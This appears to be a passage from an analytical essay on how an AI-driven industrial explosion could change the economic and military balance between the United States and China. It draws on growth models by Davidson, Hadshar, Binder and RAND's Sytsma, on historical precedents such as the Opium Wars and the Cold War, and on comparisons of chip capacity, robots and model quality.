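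Some poorer countries eventually devoted a larger share of their economies to the war than richer ones did. Japan's peak share was far higher than America's, but Broadberry and Harrison observe that Germany and Japan reached such extreme levels only shortly before they collapsed. Rich countries had the advantage of being able to mobilise quickly and sustain the effort.

Broadberry and Harrison warn against applying the pattern outside 1914–45. Before 1914, most countries were too poor, and their governments too inefficient, to put half of national income into a war. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have let a small rich country or a large poor one buy devastating force for a few billion dollars. Production still matters, though, as the shortage of shells in Ukraine showed.

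## How AI could change the growth of production

To produce more, a country usually needs more machines and more people to run them. It can build machines in months, but new workers take about 20 years to grow up. American factories avoided this delay in the 1940s partly by hiring the unemployed. The Soviet Union later relied mainly on adding machines, and each addition raised output by less. A country's existing factories and workers have therefore been a good guide to what it could produce over the next decade.

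AI could loosen this link if it leads to robots that can do most physical work. Factories could then make the robots that staff them and build more factories. Researchers call the resulting growth an industrial explosion. It would probably follow an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Output might grow so fast that how quickly a country's output doubled, and when the doubling began, would matter more than how much industry it had at the start.

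### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide AI-driven industrial growth into three stages: AI directing human workers, robot factories that run without people, and nanotechnology. Both work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They expect physical growth to start later and proceed more slowly than the intelligence explosion, because a company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, while millions of robots would take years to make.

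At first, people still do the physical work. AI systems use cameras and microphones to monitor and advise each worker, and plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a twelvefold gain that they round to about ten. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this gain could come within a few years. The tenfold estimate looks high, because twice as many workers will not produce twice as much if they have to share the same machines.

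Robots then replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast robot factories could copy themselves. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as those buildings and equipment are worth. If AI managers made the buildings and equipment two to four times as productive, the time would fall to a year or less.

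The other method estimates how soon a robot would repay its cost. Working around the clock, and twice as productively as an average labourer, a robot would do $240,000 of work a year at American wages. A $100,000 robot would therefore repay its cost in five months, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also estimates less than six months. But fast growth would require new factories, which are expensive to build quickly, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the figure to about a year. In their appendix, they conclude more cautiously that the doubling time would be "on the order of a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

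In the last stage, very small machines build things, since small objects are quicker to make than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar take their upper limit on speed from biology. They think physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Fruit flies prove that something with a brain can copy itself that fast, but they are poor evidence that engineers could build an equally fast machine and direct it to make steel.

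### Binder's estimate from industry data

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Estimates based on a single factory or robot mostly leave out the mines, railways and power stations that a factory needs. Binder includes them by using input-output tables, the American government's record of what each industry buys from every other.

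The method is easiest to see in an economy that makes only one product. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and power, wears out 10 cents of equipment, and requires 60 cents of equipment in place. That leaves 40 cents to spend on new equipment:

growth rate = (1 − 0.50 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60 = 67% a year

Output then doubles in just over a year (ln 2 ÷ 0.67). Today's economy cannot grow like this because it would have no workers to run the new equipment. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out things.

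For many industries the same balance becomes:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry, A the inputs it uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment and K the equipment it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate, g, at which all industries can expand together. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* calculates this rate for 398 American industries, using 2017 data and existing production methods.

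| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's factory hours | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Robots and computers at estimated cost, today's hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Same costs, factories run as in a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Adding costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Adding some consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

If factories ran every hour of the week, output would double every nine months, with mining costs and delays included. The cost of robots has little effect on these results. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works day and night and repays its cost in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, output would still double in just over two years at today's factory hours. Data for other rich countries give similar growth rates. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects somewhat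 faster growth there.

The method has a decent record. Its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it in 1945 to project American steel needs in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But that economy grew slowly and still depended on human workers, so the success is weak evidence that the tables can describe an economy that doubles every year. Binder's assumption of fixed technology probably makes his estimate too low in the long run. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers how much faster growth could be if engineers redesigned production for robots, for example by leaving out the parts of a factory that exist only for human workers.

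The yearly doubling would not start at once, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates the fastest way to shift from today's mix of output to one that can double every year. On that path, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, but electricity and other utilities take about four years to double the first time and about two years the second, so existing industry would still matter at the start.

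The amount invested in a robot economy matters much less once that economy provides most of its own growth. In a simplified calculation, investors put 13% of GDP into a separate robot economy each year, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, which is 130 times less, output doubles in about twelve years.

### The arithmetic of a head start

Suppose one country has three times its rival's industry, and that each can double its output every 12 months once it has automated. The smaller country needs to triple its output to draw level. If it automates first, it needs a head start of:

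12 months × log₂(3) = 19 months

After that, the two grow at the same rate and stay level. A rival's 40-month head start would cancel a tenfold advantage in industry. Binder makes the same point about countries of equal size, where a two-year head start means four times the production.

A faster doubling time can take the place of a head start. If both countries begin together, but the smaller doubles every 8 months and the larger every 12, they draw level when:

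t ÷ 8 − t ÷ 12 = log₂(3), so t = 38 months

By then the smaller country has grown 27-fold and the larger ninefold. Such a difference in growth rates is plausible, since longer factory hours alone cut Binder's doubling time from 14 months to nine. How much each country reinvests also matters. In one of Binder's examples, two countries start equal, but one consumes half its output while the other reinvests everything, and within two years the second produces twice as much as the first.

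The 19-month figure applies only once both countries are doubling every year. During the slow first phase, 19 months of extra growth adds much less to production, so the smaller country would not catch up until its rival had also finished that phase. That could take several years, during which the larger country could use its existing factories to make weapons.

### When a lead in time becomes a lead in output

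A fixed lead in time is worth more the faster the economy grows. The table shows how far ahead a two-year lead puts a country.

| Doubling time | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 30 years, roughly the recent norm | 1.05 |
| 4 years | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 4 |
| 6 months | 16 |
| 3 months | 256 |

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares countries that automate at different times to two riders in a bicycle race. If the riders are 30 seconds apart, the distance between them stays the same on the flat but grows when the leader starts downhill. The essay is about poor countries and predicts that they will automate later, partly because their wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to run saves money in Seattle, where it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, but not in Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000.

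Davidson applies the idea to great powers in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If growth kept accelerating, he argues, the leading country could end up with more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. His example uses an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose two economies have outputs of 60 and 40, each grows at a rate proportional to its output, and the larger starts out growing at 10% a year. After five years they produce 120 and 60, and after nine years 600 and 100. The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger, five years behind, but the ratio between their outputs has grown from 1.5 to 6. Under this assumption the larger economy's output becomes infinite after ten years, so something has to slow its growth before then.

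Davidson's argument therefore depends on growth continuing to accelerate. With a steady one-year doubling time, a two-year lead stays at four to one. Davidson and Hadshar expect acceleration because robots should get cheaper with practice, as aircraft and Liberty ships did. They guess from learning curves in other industries that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also derives runaway growth, in a model where AI improves with the data the economy produces. However, Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* points out that two researchers who make the same discovery contribute no more than one would. Millions of AI researchers would speed up technology only to the extent that they could divide the work into different useful tasks.

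Davidson considers several objections. One is that the other countries could trade with each other and form a bloc larger than the leader, so a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, but Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs, above all advanced chips, but Davidson thinks a leader might accept a few bad months or years in return for lasting dominance.

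Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that followers copy. A leader has to discover each technology, while its rivals can hire away its engineers, hack its computers or take its robots apart. Even revealing that a technology exists can help them, as the bombing of Hiroshima did. His modern example is o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The company published a graph of how o1's performance improved with more computing time, which made similar systems much easier to build.

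The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers. If they sold to German manufacturers, for example, German factories would make the new robots. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks this effort would most likely come from a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips.

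The earlier cases suggest that this objection is strong, but its strength depends on how fast the follower can copy. The Soviet Union took four years to copy the atomic bomb. At recent growth rates, a country with a four-year lead produces about 10% more than its follower, but if output doubled every year, it would produce 16 times as much. Copying would have to become much faster to have the same levelling effect as before. That may well happen, because stealing software is easier than copying a plutonium plant, and the follower's own AI systems could help with the copying.

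### The RAND model of lasting leads

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tries to work out when copying wins. The report, from the American research organisation RAND, models two economies in which AI can replace human labour completely. It tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI (x), in how widely its economy uses AI (z), and in chips and data centres. If chips are plentiful, and once any initial head start has faded, the first two change as follows:

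dx/dt = ax + bz

dz/dt = cx + dz

The numbers a and d are normally negative, because rivals copy and catch up. The number b measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, and c measures how much better AI increases use. If a and d are both -0.2, each advantage loses 20% a year before any gain from the other. If the two advantages are equal and b and c are both 0.1, each gains back only 10% a year, so the gap closes. If b and c are both 0.3 instead, each gains 30%, and the gap grows by 10% a year. In general, the gap closes only if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c.

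A lead can therefore last even if rivals copy steadily. It can also last if *a* is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up AI research enough to make the quality advantage self-reinforcing. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion.

The model has four cases, depending on whether chips are plentiful or scarce and whether investment responds to higher productivity quickly or slowly. Slow investment delays the income gap but does not close it. Scarce chips hold the leader back at first, but can later protect its lead if it spends its extra income on data centres faster than the follower can.

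Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

In about a fifth of the simulations, the conditions favoured convergence, and the length of the head start hardly changed that share. In the rest, they favoured a growing gap, but the gap grew so slowly that the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

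These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The value of a could fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations, or 2,500, included an intelligence explosion by assumption. Of those, 1,942 produced a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The top of the range is also a guess, based partly on the assumption that a quarter of any software speed-up would remain unavailable to rivals. The model is more useful for showing that the outcome depends almost entirely on whether AI progress accelerates itself faster than rivals can copy it.

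Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader is five times richer, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and supplies. Moderate restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of cases with one. Acting earlier generally helped. A country with a fifth of its rival's income would probably struggle to enforce such restrictions unless it controlled something the leader could not replace. Sytsma assumes that the AI systems work reliably and stay under control.

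### What could slow growth down

Energy is probably the tightest physical limit, and in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder ranks its production as the most severe bottleneck with current technology. A fourfold increase in the world's buildings and machines would use up most of the remaining oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs. One of his early estimates allowed for only four hours of battery storage, which he has since agreed is too little.

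Minerals look like less of a problem. Copper is among the hardest cases because the ore miners dig has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need ore with about 0.15% copper, and that mining each ton of copper would take roughly three times as much equipment. Below about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, and mining makes up about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would slow growth only slightly.

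Construction time is harder to avoid. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant could take six to ten months. Such plans can slip far, as at the Mesquite shell plant, which had made nothing usable after 40 months. In Binder's model, which here assumes factories run around the clock, even an average delay of a few months lengthens the first doubling of electricity output from 2.4 years to about four.

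Humanoid robots are still scarce. Denain and Rivière, in their report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the world made about 16,000 in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing because few could do useful work. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. Existing suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

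If robots suddenly became capable of most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. They base this partly on how fast wartime factories expanded, and they leave out any help from robots in building other robots. The upper range is roughly consistent with Binder's model, in which more than 20 million robots are at work after about four years.

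Advanced chips may be a worse bottleneck than reducers. A reader of Binder's first post suggested that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year could be difficult with current technology, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. The reader was unsure whether much higher spending could make up for this. Binder doubts the objection because chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he says he has not studied the question in detail. The objection is still serious, because a small industry can hold up a large one if nothing can replace its product.

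Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that such "weak links" restrain growth even when machines improve quickly everywhere else. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. His argument holds only if the freed workers can learn the remaining jobs, but it suggests that a few tasks that can't be automated would not prevent the first several doublings of output.

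A long delay before robots can do physical work at all would matter more. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which computers take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work only after 92. The example assumes that computing power grows by about 20% a year. If it doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27. It also assumes that an hour of physical work takes nearly 300 times as much computation as the central estimate for the human brain that Binder uses.

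Governments could also slow growth on purpose. Binder expects regulation to delay automation but not stop it, because a state or country that refused robots would fall behind as its neighbours grew rich, and a rival power would gain a far larger industrial base. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he maintains that doubling roughly every year is possible even under heavy regulation. Governments can act quickly, as the United States did in 2026 when it put temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

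Binder's argument about competition is convincing for factories, which companies can build wherever the rules allow. It is weaker for power plants and transmission lines, which have to be near the factories they supply and often need permits. If output doubled every year, a single two-year delay would leave a country with a quarter of the output it would otherwise have. A two-year wait for every new power plant would lengthen the doubling time itself.

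## Which historical pattern fits an AI race

The United States leads in AI and China leads in manufacturing, so fast automation could favour either country. Each of four earlier contests fits a race between them only under certain assumptions about AI. The table applies the four conditions from the historical cases.

| Precedent | Time | Gap in quality | Speed of copying | Need for large-scale industry |
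|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opium Wars | Over before the weaker side can adapt | Very large | Decades | Machine industry, but few weapons |
| Atomic bomb | A few years | Only one side has the weapon | A few years | Huge plants |
| Second World War | Long enough to build factories | Small | Within the war | Decides the outcome |
| Cold War | Decades | Wide in the newest technology | Always some years behind | Matters less than use across the economy |

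The Opium Wars are the right precedent if AI improves so fast that a country a year behind would be as ineffective against the leader as China's war junks were against British steamers. In that case, China's factories would help it as little as its handicraft industry did in 1839.

Suppose instead that AI gives its owner a new military power, such as the ability to shut down an enemy's networks, but only if the owner has enormous data centres to run it. The leader would use up much of its lead building them, while its rival caught up. The United States had a similar problem during its atomic monopoly, when for years it had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet army.

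If both countries have AI of about the same quality and fight a long war, the side that makes more drones, missiles and robots should win, just as the side that made more weapons won the Second World War. If they never fight, and AI works more like the computer than a weapon, the advantage should go to the country whose ordinary firms use AI best.

### Where the two countries stand

| | United States | China |
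|---|---|---|
| Best AI models, April 2026 | Ahead | About 8 months behind |
| Share of world AI computing capacity | 71% (five companies) | About 11% |
| Share of world manufacturing output, 2020 | 12% | 35% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2023 | 38,000 | 276,000 |

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated the gap in models. Epoch AI calculated the American share of computing capacity for the end of 2025, and the Chinese share comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The manufacturing shares come from Tobin's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025), and the robot figures are rounded industry counts.

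CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had examined, on problems in mathematics, science, software, abstract reasoning and hacking. It combined the results into one score, on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so on a problem that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

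DeepSeek's own figures put its model only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests in advance and kept some private. Easy tests also hide the gap. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on a private test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. This difference between tests helps explain why Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a gap of only 2.7%, from a Stanford study, in the same month as CAISI's tests.

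About eight months is a reasonable working figure for how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. Epoch AI finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The gap seemed to close in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a flagship model until June, and cost 40% less. But that ranking reflects which answers users prefer. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best models at hacking, which matters more in a contest between states. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

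The American lead in computing is wider. China's 11% share is measured in electrical power, which probably overstates its computing capacity because Chinese chips tend to do less work per watt. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If that growth continued and China kept its share, it would need about 19 months to reach the capacity that the five American companies already own. Chinese models trail American ones by much less than that, so Chinese developers must be getting more out of each chip, copying from American models, or both.

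The shares overstate China's manufacturing lead because they measure gross output, which counts a steel sheet once when the mill sells it and again as part of a car. Without this double counting, the lead is closer to two to one than three to one.

### A head start in AI

Some AI researchers think that a lead of a few months could be enough to win, even for a country with little industry. If AI made research 100 times faster, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress, about the gap between the weapons of 1941 and those of the 1991 Gulf War. The leader could start with few factories, because it could sell software and drug designs abroad and spend the income on materials and robots. Its rivals might not be able to catch up by copying, because the leader would have replaced each new machine by the time their engineers worked out how it functioned.

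This argument is strongest if the rivals have only human engineers. But a country eight months behind would have its own powerful AI to help with the copying. How much that AI could help depends on how much AI speeds up progress. At 100 times the normal pace, the follower would be 67 years of normal progress behind, and its AI might be far weaker than the leader's. If AI only tripled the pace, the gap would be two years of normal progress, much shorter than the Soviet Union's lag in computers.

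Research also depends on equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it took many years to build its network of suppliers and factories. A country that tried to do without ASML might lose months reinventing the machines, while ASML could sell them to the follower.

A head start in AI would also have to be long enough to offset China's advantage in manufacturing. If each country's output doubled every year once it had automated, an eight-month lead would let the United States multiply its output by about 1.6 before China automated, which is less than China's present advantage. The United States would need a lead of 12 months to draw level if China starts with twice its output, or 19 months if China starts with three times. An eight-month lead would be enough only if output doubled every eight months in the first case or every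 five months in the second. These figures are generous to the United States, since a lead in language models is not the same as a lead in robots.

The lead might also grow if American companies made their models harder to copy. Chinese developers have relied partly on distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of the method (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to block it. On 19 November 2026 the US government also began to require licences aimed at limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres.

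Both measures seem to be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because distillation had become harder. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing. This evidence is thin because it comes from anonymous sources and concerns only two companies. Z.AI did release another model that month, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

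tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. They want to know how far China could catch up if American companies slowed down for the sake of safety. The same division matters for a race at full speed. A country that learns mainly from its rival's models can follow closely but cannot overtake the rival that way, as Soviet engineers found when they copied IBM's computers. If most of China's capability is home-grown, blocking distillation will buy the United States little time.

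For now, the American lead in AI is too short for the Opium Wars to be a good precedent. Britain's advantage rested on decades of industrial development that China could not copy during the wars. AI would produce a similar advantage only if it sped up AI research faster than China could follow. Most of the results in the RAND model also depend on whether this happens.

### Factories and robots

Liza Tobin, a former American policymaker, told a congressional commission in 2025 that manufacturing was China's main strategic advantage. China's share of world manufacturing output had risen from about 9% in 2001 to 35% in 2020. She argued that China could outproduce the United States in a long war, and that American arms makers rely on China for rare earths, electronics and materials for explosives. She expects the same factories to give China an advantage as AI moves into physical industry, because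 the country that controls production also influences how a technology develops.

Robots are her best example. China aimed to make 150,000 industrial robots a year by 2020 and made 237,000 that year, then 363,000 in 2021. By early 2024 Chinese firms supplied more than half of the robots that Chinese factories bought. Only 12% of American factories use advanced robotics. A country that already makes most of the motors, gears and batteries for robots could expand production faster once AI was good enough to control the robots.

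Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on China policy in the Biden administration, similarly argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that the United States could match China's scale only by combining its strength with that of its allies. Tobin's figures support this. Japan and Germany together made 10% of the world's manufactured goods in 2020, and adding their share to America's 12% gives 22%. If output doubled every year, an eight-month lead would then be just enough to draw level with China. That assumes the allies automated as early as the United States, which would have to share its best AI with them and accept a greater risk of leaks.

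Beckley doubts that China can turn all this production into power. In a 2026 interview with Tufts Now, he agreed that no country is better at mass manufacturing, but called China's economy brittle. China imports much of its oil and food and some of its advanced technology. Its consumers are fairly poor, so it has to sell abroad, and its debts exceed 300% of GDP. His index of net resources tries to capture such costs and weaknesses.

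Beckley's most convincing point is that China depends on imported oil, which a naval blockade could cut off, much as the British fleet threatened Beijing's grain supply in 1842. His point about debt is less convincing, because governments at war have usually been able to borrow, print money or cut consumption. China is also much better placed than the Qing were, because it makes machine tools and ships as well as cloth. Even on Beckley's index, China scored 36% as high as the United States in 2023, compared with about 28% for the Soviet Union in 1970.

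Beckley also admits that the United States has trouble turning its resources into usable force. The war in Ukraine supports his point, since a much richer alliance made fewer shells than Russia. If a war lasted for years and both sides had similar AI, Tobin's argument would probably be the better guide, because China already has the factories and new ones can take years to start up.

Beckley thinks China is dangerous despite its weaknesses. He argues that rising powers often become more aggressive when their growth slows, and sees signs of this around Taiwan and in the South China Sea.

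### Use across the economy

Under Ding's theory, the contest is slower, and the country that spreads AI through most of its industries gains more than the one that invents the best models. Ding thinks the United States is better placed, mainly because its universities train a wider pool of engineers who can adapt AI to ordinary businesses. On this view, an eight-month gap between the rivals' best models matters little, since firms usually take years to reorganise around a new technology.

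Chinese factories installed about seven times as many robots as American ones in 2023, which counts against the idea that the United States is ahead in adoption. Tobin adds that 98% of American manufacturers are small or medium-sized, and many struggle to pay for new equipment. The United States may be ahead in offices and China in factories, so the advantage would depend on which kind of work AI improves more. As long as AI mostly writes, calculates and programs, the United States should gain more, because services make up most of its economy, but capable robots would shift the advantage towards China.

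Openness and low cost also help Chinese models spread. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download, modify and run it on their own computers. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with the most similar American model on seven tests and found it cheaper on five, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. For most offices, a cheap model that is eight months behind may be good enough, much as the T-34 was good enough to produce in huge numbers. Foreign firms can use these models too, so their spread does not benefit only China.

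Ding's theory might also stop applying if AI became capable enough. In past industrial revolutions, new technology spread slowly because few people knew how to install and adapt it. An AI system that could do an engineer's work would remove much of this shortage, since any country with enough computing power could run millions of copies. Money, regulation and the supply of chips would then limit adoption more than education would.

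The Cold War is the closest of the four precedents to the race as it stands in 2026. The United States and China are not at war, the United States leads in the newest technology, and China leads on several measures of physical output. But China is a stronger competitor than the Soviet Union was. It trades with most of the world, and its firms face competition, so they have better reasons to innovate than Soviet managers had. It also makes many goods the United States needs, whereas the United States could do without Soviet steel.

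### Losing the AI race and winning the industrial one

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states might lose the race to advanced AI but still win industrial dominance, because they could have a built-in advantage in an industrial explosion.

An authoritarian government may be able to catch up with a rival that automates first, because it can approve power plants over local objections, hold down consumption and put the savings into more factories. In Binder's model, output doubles in 14 months if the economy reinvests almost everything and in 26 months if people consume part of it. Suppose the United States starts with half of China's output and automates three years earlier, but doubles its output only every 26 months. The United States is 30% ahead when China begins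 to automate. China then doubles its output every 14 months and catches up within a year.

Memory chips are a small-scale precedent. Japanese firms, and later Korean ones, could license or copy the leader's design and win on production.

The weak point is the assumption that a democracy would keep consuming rather than reinvest. The United States devoted about 40% of its output to war in the 1940s, and voters might accept a few years of restraint if they believed China was about to outgrow them. With output rising so fast, they could reinvest most of it and still become richer. Authoritarian states have also wasted a lot of investment. The Soviet Union kept investing a larger share of its output, but by the 1970s its productivity had almost stopped growing.

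A country with better AI could also use its lead to slow its rival, for example by tightening controls on chips. China would then have plenty of robot bodies but worse software to run them. The mixed outcome is therefore most likely if good AI spreads quickly while the West is still slow to issue permits and build power plants. In another episode, Forethought discusses whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, but a lead in space would matter only after an industrial explosion was well under way.

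### Where the precedents break down

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, which makes it easier to copy than any earlier weapon. After Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, the Soviets still had to build reactors and extract plutonium. A government that stole a model's file would have the finished product and would need only the computers to run it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, told 80,000 Hours that Chinese theft of a leading American model was "quite plausible".

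Even if China stole an American model, the United States could run more copies of it, because the five American companies have more than six times China's chip capacity. Theft would therefore turn a contest of quality into one of mass, in which the United States has the advantage. The stolen model would also become outdated, so China would have to steal the next one or improve the first by itself. American companies could make distillation harder by keeping their best models for internal use, but they would lose sales and slow the spread of AI through the American economy.

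The hardware also makes mass and quality harder to separate in AI. Germany could make a better tank than the T-34 while making far fewer tanks. In AI, more chips usually allow a developer to train a better model and try more experiments, so quantity improves quality. China's manufacturing strength does not yet help it in this way, because it cannot make the most advanced chips in large numbers. If it learned to do so, China might soon have the best AI as well as the most factories.

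The American lead in chips also depends on another country's factories. Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American data centres. Taiwan is less than 200 kilometres from China, which claims it, whereas the Manhattan Project's plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford lay behind two oceans, out of reach of any Soviet attack. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old at any time, so a war that stopped production would quickly slow AI progress in both countries. The United States would still have the larger stock of chips, and Tobin notes that the Taiwanese firm has begun making advanced chips in Arizona. Even so, an attack on Taiwan could take away much of the American advantage.

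Nuclear weapons are the biggest difference from the world wars. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot force Russia to surrender, because Russia could destroy American cities. China has a smaller arsenal that can also reach them. Even if the American or Chinese economy grew to many times the size of the other, the richer country might still be unable to dictate terms.

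Davidson and MacAskill suggest that producing twice as much as a rival could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. At recent growth rates, an economy doubles in roughly 30 years. But that growth came largely from better technology, whereas an early industrial explosion might come mostly from building more of the same robots. A country with twice as many robots would not necessarily know how to find submarines or stop ballistic missiles. The argument is stronger if AI improves technology as fast as it expands production, because better sensors and defences could eventually let the leader destroy or block most of its rival's missiles.

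Deterrence also leaves room for smaller wars of attrition. Russia's nuclear weapons have helped keep NATO's armies out of Ukraine, but the war there has used up millions of shells and drones. China and the United States could fight over Taiwan in a similar way, each avoiding attacks that might bring a nuclear reply. Missile stocks would matter in the first weeks and factories after that. The greatest danger might come earlier, if one government believed its rival's AI would soon make its nuclear weapons useless and decided to act while they still worked.
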